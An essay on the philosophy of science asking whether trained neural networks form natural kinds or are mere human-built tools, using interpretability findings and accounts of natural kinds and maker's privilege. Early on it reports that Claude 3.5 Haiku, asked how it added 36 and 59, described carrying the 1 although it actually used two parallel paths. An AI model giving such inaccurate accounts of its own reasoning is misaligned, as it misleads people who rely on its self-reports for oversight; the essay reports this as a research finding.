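# Are Neural Networks Natural Kinds or Human-Built Tools, and What Does the Answer Mean for Studying Them?

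## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. What it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. People write the program, but an automatic procedure sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs on a set of examples. Neural networks now write software, predict the shapes of proteins and play Go at a superhuman level, and a field of research tries to explain how they do it. One can see this research as something like biology or astronomy, the study of a part of the world with its own regularities, or as an engineer's inspection of a machine, worth doing only to the extent that the machine is worth having.

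Explaining how a network works is difficult even when the task is addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59 without writing down any intermediate steps. (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the full technical account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.) One path through the network roughly estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. Anthropic's staff had considered that the model might have memorised a large addition table, or that it might follow the longhand method taught in schools. They have every weight of the model but could not read its method off the numbers, and they write that the strategies a model picks up in training are "inscrutable to us, the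 model's developers".

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to write such descriptions by imitating people's, but had to learn to add with no example to copy. The researchers acknowledge that even on short prompts their method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needs some hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

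### What people choose and what training settles

Most of a network consists of a few kinds of block, repeated many times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one of the commonest blocks as

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that arrives from earlier in the network, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function. In the original version of this block, $\sigma$ replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. So the block multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds them up, sets negative results to zero, then multiplies and adds again. Engineers choose the form of this expression, the function $\sigma$, the size of the tables and how many blocks to stack. They do not choose the entries in the tables,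 which number in the billions in a large model. Researchers call the numbers that flow through the blocks, such as $h$, activations. These change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

A language model is a network trained to predict text. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word (or word fragment). A learning rule calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have made the actual next word more probable, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions over enough text, the predictions become good. To write, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers usually add more training that rewards the kinds of answer they prefer, but there too they choose what to reward and the training procedure sets the weights.

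The training recipe consists of the architecture (which blocks, how many, in what order), the data, the objective (here, predicting the next word) and the learning rule. Barez and colleagues say that people specify how models learn, not what they learn. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, and don't need to in order to get a capable system. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers using two parallel paths, which nothing in its recipe specified.

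Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that physicists usually begin with observations and look for the mathematics behind them. Researchers who study a neural network have the complete mathematics from the start. They can compute the output for any input and repeat every experiment exactly, but they still have to make observations to find out what the mathematics means.

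The research that tries to do so is called mechanistic interpretability. It explains a network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. Barez and colleagues require it to study the network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and to test causal claims by intervening on those internals. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many people use the term more narrowly, for one particular set of assumptions and techniques within that broad project.

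The field's two basic units are features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Dallas being in Texas and then a feature for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence than the features' activity alone because it shows that the intermediate step affected the output.

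### Three questions in one

The question of whether a trained network is natural or artificial combines at least three questions. The first is whether people made it or it came about without them. The second is whether it belongs to a group that we can generalise about by studying some of its members. The third is whether it is worth studying for its own sake.

Philosophers discuss generalisation under the heading of natural kinds. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided and not only our interests, so "natural" describes the grouping, not the origin of its members. A good sign of a natural kind is that it has projectible properties, meaning properties that we can find in some members and reliably infer in the rest. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) gives the example of copper. Every sample so far has conducted electricity, so we may expect the next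 one to do the same. By contrast, we can infer almost nothing else about an object if we know only that it is white.

A natural kind can include human-made things, and a naturally occurring material can fail to be a natural kind, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) show. Vitamin C made in a factory belongs to the same chemical kind as the vitamin C in an orange. Rutherfordium is a synthetic element, yet it seems as good a candidate for a natural kind as any other element. Jade occurs naturally but is not a natural kind, because two different minerals share the name. The encyclopedia treats bismuth germanate, a wholly synthetic compound that physicists use in particle detectors, as a less certain case.

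One must also specify which group of networks is in question, because findings might generalise across one group but not another. The group could be all trained networks, all language models, or all networks that contain a certain circuit.

Whether something is a natural kind also doesn't settle whether it deserves study. Geologists study the Earth, which is a single planet, and there are presumably many chemical compounds that are natural kinds but that nobody has reason to investigate. A thing merits study for its own sake when understanding it would be worthwhile even if that understanding never helped anyone build, repair or control anything. Barez and colleagues claim something like this for networks. They say that wanting to know how a complicated system works is one of the oldest motives in science, and that researchers can inspect and alter a network's internal states, unlike a brain's.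 They also give a different reason, which is that a network trained on chess or Go may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate. People could learn those solutions by studying the network, but the knowledge they gained would be about the game.

"Artefact" also needs care because it has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets out the standard philosophical definition, on which an artefact is an object that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. This excludes wood shavings, because the carver did not mean to produce them, a stick thrown for a dog, because nobody has modified it, and paper torn up for no reason, because it serves no further purpose. An older edition of *Artifact* notes that in experimental science the word means a result that comes from the experimental set-up and not from the phenomenon under study. "Spurious by-product" is a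 clearer name for such a result.

Writers on neural networks use "artefact" in both senses. Barez and colleagues call networks artefacts because people built them. Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms it found may contain artefacts of its tools. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls for a "theory of artifacts" in deep learning, and he also means spurious by-products. One can therefore doubt the two-path account of addition for two separate reasons. The paths may be a spurious by-product of the method, and the network may not add that way, which better experiments could settle. Or the network may add that way but, as an artefact, be of no scientific interest, and experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku alone will not settle whether that is so.

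### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about the scientific standing of this research could argue as follows.

1. Only natural kinds merit science in their own right.
2. Trained networks are human-built tools.
3. No human-built tool is a natural kind.
4. So explaining trained networks has only engineering value.

The ideas behind this argument are old. Aristotle held that natural things have their origin in themselves, while products of craft have theirs in the maker, and he doubted that products of craft exist in the full sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many twentieth-century metaphysicians relied on physics and biology to decide what exists, and excluded pots and chairs because no science deals with them. Something close to premise 1 also appears in computing. A blog post in Communications of the ACM (2022) describes science as the search for regularities in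 naturally occurring phenomena. It says researchers now probe large trained models much as biologists probe organisms, and calls the result a kind of natural science, "even if an ersatz one". Ayonrinde and Jaburi drop that qualification and call interpretability a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal.

A single good counterexample would refute premise 1. It would have to be a subject worth studying for itself whose objects form no natural kind, and the Earth or the history of a particular language might be one. A more drastic objection comes from conventionalists, who hold that no classification, even in chemistry, reflects divisions that exist apart from us. If they are right, premise 1 implies that no science has a subject worth studying for itself, and few people would keep the premise if it had that consequence. Showing that scientific methods work on networks would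 not be enough to answer the sceptic. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that four familiar accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do to any scientific phenomenon. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges researchers to adopt strategies of discovery from the life sciences. The sceptic can grant both points, since a dishwasher can be explained scientifically too, and the second paper bases its case for borrowing from the life sciences on society's need for safe systems, which is an engineer's reason.

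Premise 2 looks the safest, since companies build language models deliberately and sell them. To reject it, one would have to show that researchers study something the makers did not make on purpose. The standard definition leaves some room for this because it excludes unintended by-products, and the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that an artefact's actual character is always much richer than the character its author intended. Anthropic intended a model that predicts text and answers questions. Nobody intended the two paths, so perhaps they are by-products, like the shavings from a carving. But shavings fall away from the carving, whereas the two paths are part of how the model does its job. A sceptic will say that a working part of a tool still belongs to the tool, whoever or whatever devised it.

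A tool is a single thing and a kind is a group, so premise 3 must mean that no class of tools, grouped as tools, is a natural kind. The usual reason is that people's intentions and habits determine what counts as a corkscrew, so the class depends on us in a way that copper does not. An opponent could deny this dependence, as the philosopher Crawford Elder does for artefacts such as floor lamps, which people copy from earlier examples because those worked. Or an opponent could accept the dependence but deny that it matters, as Amie Thomasson does when she rejects independence from minds as the test of whether a kind is real. For networks, the most direct reply to premise 3 would be evidence that separately trained networks come to share features, circuits or representations that no one put there. Researchers call this hypothesis universality.

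Even if all three premises are true, the sceptic's conclusion needs a further premise, namely that everything worth explaining about a network concerns it as a tool. A copper kettle is a human-built tool, and kettles are not a natural kind, but the kettle is also a piece of copper, and copper is a natural kind. A network could likewise be a tool and also belong to some other grouping that reflects how the world is divided.

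The argument has a further gap, because a network that does not merit science in its own right may still have scientific value. Sharkey and colleagues separate the scientific benefits of interpretability from its engineering benefits. Among the scientific benefits they count what people might learn about proteins from a network that predicts protein structure better than any human-designed method. A network studied in that way is a stand-in, a system that people study to learn about another. Proteins are natural objects whatever the network is. To reach step 4, then, the sceptic must also hold that people can learn nothing from trained networks except about the networks themselves.

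## What makes a kind natural, and whether a made thing can qualify

Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument, that no human-built tool is a natural kind, is true on some accounts of natural kinds and false on others. On all four main accounts, gold is a natural kind and the collection of objects within a kilometre of one's nose is not. The accounts differ on what gold has that the collection lacks, and so on which human-made things also have it.

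Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, argues that "natural" in "natural kind" means "not arbitrary" rather than "not artificial". If it meant "not artificial", Premise 3 would be true by definition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers accept that some kinds of artefact, such as hand axes and canoes, are natural kinds.

### Four accounts of natural kinds

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a natural kind has a hidden essence, which science may take centuries to find. Gold is the element with 79 protons in every nucleus. Kripke argued that a metal with a different number would not be gold, even if it had gold's colour, weight and shine. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He concluded that the liquid would not be water, even if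 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two apart.

Khalidi lists four conditions that essentialists often place on the essential properties of a kind. All members of the kind have them, and nothing else does. The kind has them necessarily, in any circumstances in which it exists. They are intrinsic, so an object has them whatever its relations to other things. They are microstructural, like the number of protons in a nucleus. Chemical elements seem to meet all four conditions, but biological species do not. No genetic sequence belongs to all and only the fruit flies of one species. The flies are united by common descent, which is a relation to other organisms. Some essentialists conclude that species are not natural kinds, while others relax the conditions and allow a common origin to serve as an essence.

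According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nathan Salmon objects that the Twin Earth argument also needs a premise about essences. To get from "this sample of water is H₂O" to "all water must be H₂O", one has to assume that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. That assumption does not follow from a theory of how words refer.

In 1843, John Stuart Mill instead judged a kind by how much we can infer about a thing from its membership of that kind. He thought the members of a real kind share an inexhaustible number of properties beyond the ones we use to pick them out. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought a single further property was enough. Khalidi makes the notion of inference more exact by calling a property P projectible relative to a property Q if we can legitimately infer that something with P also has Q. If a sample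 is beryllium, we can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin. Since projectibility is a relation between two properties, a group can support inferences about some properties but not others.

Mill sometimes wrote as if it were a brute fact that the properties of a kind go together. Two early critics, Franklin and Franklin, replied in 1888 that this could not be a coincidence, and that either a causal law connects the properties or the objects have a common origin.

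Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, builds on the causal answer. On his account, many natural kinds consist of a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. He calls these mechanisms homeostatic, a term from physiology for the processes that keep a body's condition stable. No single property has to be present in every member. His main example is biological species. Members of a species share many features imperfectly, and interbreeding helps keep those features together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a beard worm that lives at hot vents on the ocean floor. It has no digestive tract and depends on bacteria inside its body, which it supplies with hydrogen sulphide and methane. A worm that lacked a property the bacteria need would not survive, so that property stays in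 the cluster.

Property-cluster kinds have vague boundaries, and Boyd thinks they should. New species arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so a definition that put every organism on one side or the other would misrepresent evolution. Boyd also holds that the more we use a kind for induction or explanation, the more its definition must depend on facts about the world rather than convention. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain little convention, while the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. "Legally married in New York State" is a mixture, because it involves both consent, which matters to psychological explanation, and rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy. By this rule, a kind can still be natural if people made its members.

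Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon objected in 2015 that scientists use many kinds that do not fit the cluster account. Khalidi describes two of their examples. Biologists identify some kinds of gene by what the genes help to produce. But different DNA sequences can yield the same product, and one sequence can yield different products in different contexts, so no single mechanism corresponds to the kind. Microbiologists sort bacteria into species by several measurable criteria, none of which is a causal mechanism. Ereshefsky and Reydon propose judging the practice of classification instead of asking what holds a kind together. Roughly, they count the kinds in a classification as natural if its principles fit its aims, evidence could count against it, and it continues to lead to new results.

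The bacteria are the weaker example. The philosopher Olivier Lemeire replied that the scheme is a practical convenience, and that even scientists who use it call it arbitrary. The genes are harder to dismiss, and Khalidi agrees that members of one kind can have different internal mechanisms. His own account keeps the causes but doesn't require a mechanism. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning diagrams of causes rather than neural networks. Each property is a dot, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A kind is a dot, or a group of dots, from which many arrows lead, in a pattern that recurs in the world. For beryllium, the central dot is atomic number 4, and arrows run from it to properties such as melting point and density. Some of these effects also need background conditions. A single atom of beryllium has no melting point, and the metal is rigid only across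 certain temperatures.

Khalidi includes what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls historical kinds, because a causal pattern can extend over time. Their members resemble each other because they are copies of one another or of a common model, usually made in similar surroundings and often because the earlier ones served some function. Members of other kinds share a type of history without being copies. All sedimentary rocks, for example, form when water, wind or gravity deposits particles that later become compacted. Khalidi also accepts functional kinds, whose members share a causal role but no common structure. One thermostat contains a strip of two metals and another a thermocouple, but both switch the heating on when the room gets cold. He says such kinds can also arise without design or natural selection. Newtonian fluids, for example, have many different molecular structures, but the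 viscosity of each does not depend on the force applied to it.

Critics object that this account admits too much, since almost any causal regularity would count as a kind. Khalidi accepts that a property that regularly causes just one other could be a kind, but thinks such cases are rare. He also concedes that nobody has a causal explanation of why an electron's mass, charge and spin go together. But these three properties do explain the rest of the electron's behaviour, so causation still accounts for part of the cluster.

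### Five test cases

The table applies the four accounts to two naturally familiar substances, an element that people have to manufacture, and two artefacts.

| Case | Hidden essence | Many inductions | Property cluster | Node in a causal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Yes: 79 protons | Yes | Doubtful: no mechanism maintains it | Yes |
| Synthetic vitamin C | Yes: its molecular structure | Yes | Doubtful, as with gold | Yes |
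| Einsteinium | Yes: 99 protons | Yes | Doubtful, as with gold | Yes |
| Screwdriver | No | Few | Weakly: copying and use | Weakly |
| 1969 Plymouth Valiant | No, unless a shared origin counts | Yes | Yes: one plan | Yes: a copied kind |

The doubts about gold are a problem for the cluster account only if every natural kind must be a cluster, and Khalidi notes that Boyd later denied this. Synthetic vitamin C raises no new difficulty, because it is the same molecule as the vitamin C in fruit.

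Einsteinium is a better test of whether human making matters, because nobody has found it in nature in any measurable amount. Researchers first identified it in the debris of a hydrogen bomb test in 1952, and laboratories now make tiny quantities in reactors. People produced every sample anyone has studied. But nobody chose its chemical properties, and researchers had to measure them as they would for an element dug out of the ground. All the accounts that count gold as a natural kind also count einsteinium, for the same reasons.

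If we know only that something is a screwdriver, by contrast, we can infer that it turns screws and probably that it has a handle, but not what it is made of or whether it has a motor. Putnam thought that even artefact terms worked like "gold". He imagined that we discover that pencils are organisms, and argued that they would still be pencils, so the word must refer to things of a certain nature rather than to whatever fits our description. Stephen Schwartz replied that the story doesn't show this. If all our pencils turned out to be organisms, a factory could still start making lifeless ones, and they would be pencils too, because they would have the right form and function. Being a pencil doesn't depend on a hidden nature, whereas a yellow metal whose atoms don't have 79 protons is not gold, even if it can be used for everything gold is used for.

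Schwartz seems to be right about pencils and screwdrivers, but the properties of screwdrivers are still connected, because people copy old ones that worked and the tips have to fit the screws on sale. Khalidi therefore mentions screwdrivers as a possible historical kind. But the copying is loose, and only features that matter for turning screws tend to survive it, so the kind supports few inductions.

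Millikan's example of the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, a car model, supports many more inductions. A mechanic who has repaired several Valiants can predict where the next one's parts will be, which spares will fit it and perhaps which parts will wear out first. These inductions work because the factory built all the cars to one plan from similar materials. No feature inside a car makes it a Valiant the way the number of protons makes an atom gold. If another company built a perfect replica, many people would say it was not a Valiant, but the mechanic could repair it in the same way. An essentialist who accepts common origin as an essence, as some do for species, could count the Valiant as a natural kind.

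The screwdriver and the Valiant are both human-built tools, but they differ in how tightly a causal process ties their properties together. If that tightness is what makes a kind natural, premise 3 is false. To keep the premise, the sceptic has to add a requirement that excludes the Valiant no matter how many inductions it supports. The usual candidate is mind-independence.

### Must a natural kind be independent of minds?

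The argument for such a requirement is that we discover what gold is, and can be wrong about it, because its nature doesn't depend on what we think. If our purposes made a thing what it is, we would have no comparable nature to discover. On this argument, no class of tools, such as screwdrivers, can be a natural kind, because people's purposes determine what belongs to it. Ereshefsky (2019), in *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility*, lists several prominent philosophers who accept the requirement, but he thinks it conflicts with successful science.

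His counterexamples from the natural sciences are synthetic chemicals, genetically modified organisms and selectively bred organisms. All of them exist because of people, yet they have features that scientists study, and classifying them helps scientists predict what they will do. Khalidi makes a similar point about the domestic dog. Breeders' ideas about dogs have changed dogs' bodies and behaviour over many generations, but breeders did not control every change and could not make a dog healthy by deciding that it was.

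A defender of mind-independence could answer that these are the wrong sort of dependence. Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, makes that answer harder to give by arguing that anyone who infers that a kind is unreal from its dependence on minds must first specify the relation of dependence and then show why it makes the kind unreal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following André Kukla, sets out three candidates. Material dependence means that scientists produce the thing, as when they purify a chemical and bring about a reaction in a laboratory. Causal dependence, in Kukla's sense, means that people's belief in a fact causes it to be true, as when a belief that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. Constitutive dependence means that the fact consists partly in what people think, as a convention exists because people hold that it does.

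Material dependence on people cannot disqualify a kind, because that would exclude einsteinium. Broader causal dependence is not much of a threat either. Boyd argues that realists can accept that our theories and classifications have enormous effects on the things we classify, as long as these effects occur through ordinary causes. Realists deny that adopting a classification can change what things do in some further way, without any causes in between. For example, an engineer who believes that a network can add may train it until it can, but the belief alone will not change the network's weights.

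The case against artefacts is stronger when it rests on constitutive dependence. Part of being a screwdriver is being for turning screws, and only creatures with purposes can give a thing that role. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, adds that such dependence protects people from some kinds of error about their own artefacts. Khalidi replies that minds are real and evolved, so a kind that depends on them can be real too. Emotions are mental by nature, but psychologists can still study them. Human minds are not special in this respect, since the preferences of peahens have helped to shape the peacock's tail. But the peacock example concerns causal dependence, and the reply about emotions will not satisfy anyone who distinguishes being real from being a natural kind.

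*Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) distinguishes cases that this debate often treats as one. A recession can happen in a society where nobody has the concept of a recession. Money requires people to have attitudes towards money in general, though not towards each coin. A person is a permanent resident only if they meet the rules for that status and people apply it to them individually. The two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers are like a recession, because they existed in the model before Anthropic's researchers had a concept of them. Being a Claude model is more like being a permanent resident, because Anthropic decides which networks get the name.

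Ereshefsky proposes replacing mind-independence with defeasibility, which requires a classification of natural kinds to link at least some properties in a way that evidence could refute. For example, the classification of gold links atomic number 79 to conducting electricity, and an experiment could in principle show that this is wrong. If a government decreed that every permanent resident must be able to swim a hundred metres, no survey could find a permanent resident, so defined, who can't swim that far, because the government's rule creates the link. A Canadian hundred-dollar bill is a mixed case, because the Bank of Canada decides what the bill consists of but economists have to find out how many are in circulation.

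Ereshefsky's test explains why people can still make discoveries about things they made, but it is easy to pass. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, passes even though it does not exist. Permanent residents pass too if researchers ask about their household income. Ereshefsky accepts that defeasibility is necessary but not sufficient, and says he is describing which classifications serve science, not what natural kinds are in themselves. So the fact that claims about Valiants can be false does not show that Valiants reflect a division in the world.

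Defenders of mind-independence can apply the requirement more carefully, to whatever holds a kind's properties together rather than to the kind's members. Synthetic elements such as einsteinium can then qualify, because nuclear physics unites their samples even though people made them. Tools qualify less easily, because what unites them is often a plan like the factory's plan for Valiants, which came from the minds of engineers. But calling trained networks tools does not settle whether they qualify, because what unites a group of networks depends on the group.

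### Which networks would be the kind?

The narrowest candidate is one set of weights together with its copies. A company can run many copies of a trained network at once, and what researchers learn about how one copy processes a given input holds for all of them, so this candidate easily passes Mill's test. It fits the hidden-essence account less well. The weights are intrinsic and exact, as an essence should be, but if they are the essence, then a tiny change to one weight out of billions would produce a new kind, even though the network would do almost everything as before. Boyd's account fits better because copying explains why the properties occur together, and the account allows small deviations. On that view, the kind could also include copies that a company has trained a little further, and its boundary would be vague, like that of a species.

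But it is not obvious that a network and its copies form a kind. Khalidi requires a kind to have a causal pattern that recurs, which excludes one-off things such as the Andromeda galaxy or the French Revolution. Copies of a network do recur, but one could also regard them as a single thing in many places. Some biologists and philosophers similarly regard each species as an individual, with organisms as its parts. Khalidi thinks species can be individuals for some purposes and kinds for others, and the same may be true of networks. If a researcher examines one copy and correctly predicts the behaviour of the next, the prediction shows mainly that the copying worked, and she has learned about a single network, as a geologist studying the Earth learns about a single planet.

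A product family, such as all the networks that a company sells under the name Claude or GPT, is the weakest candidate and the one to which the sceptic's premise applies best. The company decides what belongs to the family and could give the name to a network with a different architecture and freshly trained weights, so the family has no hidden essence. It may still support some inductions, because developers reuse data, methods and preferences about how a model should answer. Someone could discover that its members share a fault that nobody chose, so the family can pass Ereshefsky's test. On the causal accounts, however, the reused data and methods would explain the fault, rather than membership in the family, and a competitor's products might share them.

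One could instead group networks by architecture. Most current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. All transformers share this design, and we can infer a good deal from it. In the standard version, for example, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the network makes between positions. But this follows from the definition by arithmetic, and Ereshefsky requires links that are not true by definition, mathematics or logic. An untrained transformer with random weights also has the architecture, but it can neither add nor name the capital of Texas. For architecture to define a natural kind of trained network, transformers must turn out to learn similar things in ways that do not simply follow from the design.

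The broadest of the usual candidates is all networks trained by gradient descent, the standard type of learning rule. Like sedimentary rocks, these networks share a type of history but no common ancestor. The group has no essence on Kripke's and Putnam's account, because a network with the same internal structure as a trained one would not belong if someone had typed in its weights by hand. On Khalidi's account, a shared history is enough if it is part of the causal structure of the world, and it helps if the history leaves traces. Sedimentary rocks vary widely in composition, but many have visible layers because of how they formed. Training might similarly hold a cluster of properties together across very different networks. If it leaves few common traces, knowing that a network belongs to the group will tell us little else about it.

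The features and circuits inside networks are a different sort of candidate, because the members of the kind are parts of networks. For example, the kind might be the two-path circuit for addition, with instances in different networks as its members. If researchers found it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku and its copies, there would be no more reason to call it a kind than to call the whole network one. If it appeared in many separately trained networks, it would be a strong candidate on Mill's account and on both causal accounts. Nobody would have planned it or copied it from one network to another, so even the careful version of mind-independence would give little reason to exclude it. People's choice of data and objective would still have helped to cause it, but that alone wouldn't disqualify it, since people also help to cause einsteinium.

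Whether a circuit has a hidden essence depends on how one identifies it. Two networks could carry out the same addition procedure with quite different arrangements of weights. Khalidi gives a biological parallel. Arctic cod and Antarctic notothenioid fish both produce antifreeze proteins that protect them from the cold, but they use different genes to do so. Such cases belong to different kinds if members of a kind must share a microstructure, but to the same kind if a shared function is enough. A circuit identified purely by its function could in principle also occur in a brain.

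Researchers may also find the same circuit in two networks only because they described both loosely. The philosopher Carl Craver raises a similar worry about Boyd's mechanisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same kind, depend partly on convention. For circuits, the best protection is to fix the description before looking at the second network, and then to test whether interventions have the effects the description predicts.

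Khalidi argues that natural kinds often cut across each other. A biologist studying development groups a lobster larva with honeybee larvae, while one studying species groups it with adult lobsters. Like the copper kettle, a trained network can belong to several groups at once, including a product family that is mostly convention and others that depend on its architecture, training or circuits. Even if the sceptic shows that the product family is not a natural kind, the circuits might still be natural kinds.

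## Whether makers already know what they have made

If people's purposes decide what counts as a screwdriver, then the people who make screwdrivers presumably know what a screwdriver is. Thomasson has worked out the best-known argument for this claim, and it is fairly persuasive about screwdrivers. It falls well short of supporting a sceptic about the study of neural networks, who could argue that companies make language models deliberately, so their engineers must know what they have made, and a researcher who investigates a model can only rediscover what they could have told her.

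### The argument for maker's privilege

Thomasson restricts her argument to kinds whose members must be intended products, such as cups and knives. For any such kind K, her argument is roughly as follows.

1. An object is a K only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a K.
2. A person can intend to make a K only if she has a substantive idea of what Ks are and means to give the object the features that this idea includes.
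3. Her intention largely succeeds only if the object ends up with most of those features.
4. So if any Ks exist, their makers have an idea of what Ks are that is largely true of the things they made.

It follows that makers cannot be largely wrong about what defines the kinds of thing they make, an advantage called maker's privilege. Nobody has a similar privilege about gold, because whether something is gold doesn't depend on anyone's idea of gold.

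The word "largely" in the first premise allows for bad workmanship. A potter whose cup has a gap in the base has still made a cup, though a bad one, unlike a potter whose clay flies off the wheel. For the second premise, Thomasson borrows cases from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Someone who knows nothing of chess can't turn a penny into a pawn just by wanting it to be "one of those", and a madman who heaps up dirt and calls it a chair has not made a chair. An inventor has no earlier examples to match, but she still needs some idea of what she is making, because otherwise nothing would count as success.

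How far the privilege extends depends on the kind. All tailors who make double-breasted waistcoats have roughly the same idea of what one is. But keys have changed from pieces of metal to plastic hotel cards, so a locksmith's privilege covers only the keys of his own time and tradition.

People can also be wrong about whether they are makers. The philosopher James Nelson imagined that pencils turn out to be devices that aliens use to monitor us, and concluded that we could all be wrong about what pencils are. Thomasson replies that the aliens, who made the devices in this story, know what they are, and that the people who believed they were manufacturing pencils had made nothing.

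The conclusion covers only what makes something a K. Makers can be ignorant of any other fact about Ks, including their chemical properties and their effects on the world. Thomasson mentions the effect of the printing press on the growth of religion in Europe, which no printer knew just by being a printer. She also excludes groupings that rest on a feature nobody intended, such as "seconds", the faulty goods that people produce without intending the fault.

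### Can an inventor be wrong about her own invention?

*Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege* (Verdejo, 2014) offers a counterexample even to the narrow conclusion. Caroline lives in a community that has never had sofas. She thinks of one, builds it, leaves a note on it saying that it is a sofa and is for sitting on, and dies. In one version, her neighbours believe the note and sofas soon fill their living rooms. In another, they decide that the note is mistaken and the object is a work of art or a religious object. They put it in a museum, and artists make copies, many of which would collapse if anyone sat on them. Verdejo calls these objects "safos". He holds that in the second version Caroline made the first safo and was wrong about what sort of thing it was.

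In Verdejo's view, Caroline had the concept of a safo all along, together with a false belief about safos, and never had the concept of a sofa. He assumes anti-individualism, the view that which concepts a person has depends partly on her physical and social surroundings, and the second community never contains any sofas. He therefore rejects the description that seems more natural, that she made a sofa and her neighbours misunderstood it.

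Verdejo considers several replies. The first is that Caroline still knows a lot about safos, such as their shape and what materials suit them. Verdejo agrees, but points out that anyone needs some such knowledge to think about safos at all, so it is not special to makers. The second is that an inventor simply stipulates what her invention is. He answers that a person who refuses to defer to her community can stipulate what any of her words mean, whether or not she made the thing, and that some public standard must decide what counts as a chair if Bloom's madman is to be wrong. The third is that Caroline made a sofa and the neighbours later turned it into a safo, as chess players can turn a penny into a pawn. Verdejo says this abandons anti-individualism, because it lets Caroline's private intentions settle what she made before she died. He thinks that if she had only been in a coma and woke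 up to protest, she ought to accept that she had made the first safo.

The argument is weakest on timing. The philosopher Tyler Burge, who did most to establish anti-individualism, described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient is wrong because doctors already use the word only for a disease of the joints. When Caroline builds her sofa, no usage exists yet for her to defer to, so Verdejo has to say that her thoughts depend partly on what her neighbours decide after her death. He accepts this on the grounds that communities have histories. But believing that people's surroundings shape their concepts doesn't commit anyone to believing that later events do too.

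Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of concepts. She takes an example from the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who suggest that Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and that later users made it a means of talking over long distances. If so, and if the maker's intention decides what an artefact is, every telephone is a hearing aid. A defender of maker's privilege could reply that Bell's real intention was more general, that the telephone has both functions, that users' intentions count too, or that the users created a second kind of artefact out of the first. Koslicki finds the first three replies unsatisfactory. The first, for example, credits Bell with a vague intention to convert sound into electrical signals when he had a more specific one.

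The telephone is a better counterexample than the sofa, and language models are a similar case, since users keep finding new uses for them. But both examples concern what an artefact is for, while the sceptic's argument requires makers to know how a network works. Even if Thomasson is right about everything, the privileged knowledge she attributes to makers doesn't include how their artefacts work.

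### What the makers of a network know

To make something of the kind "language model", engineers must intend to make a network that predicts text and have a roughly correct idea of what that involves. They meet both conditions, so they can't be largely wrong about what a language model is. They also know much more, because they chose the training recipe and can read every weight. But for each thing they know, there is something closely related that they have to find out.

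| Makers know | Makers have to find out |
|---|---|
| The architecture, and so the arithmetic in every block | What the blocks compute together |
| Every weight | Which features and circuits the weights give rise to |
| The training data | What the network memorised, and what general methods it learned |
| The objective and the rewards | Whether those rewards produced the behaviour they wanted |
| The output for any input they try | The outputs for inputs nobody has tried |

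The left-hand column credits makers with too much knowledge, because nobody has read all the text that goes into a large language model. Nothing in the right-hand column is part of the idea that guided the makers. The two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers are useful, unlike the fault in one of Thomasson's seconds, but people produced both without intending to, so maker's privilege does not apply to the paths.

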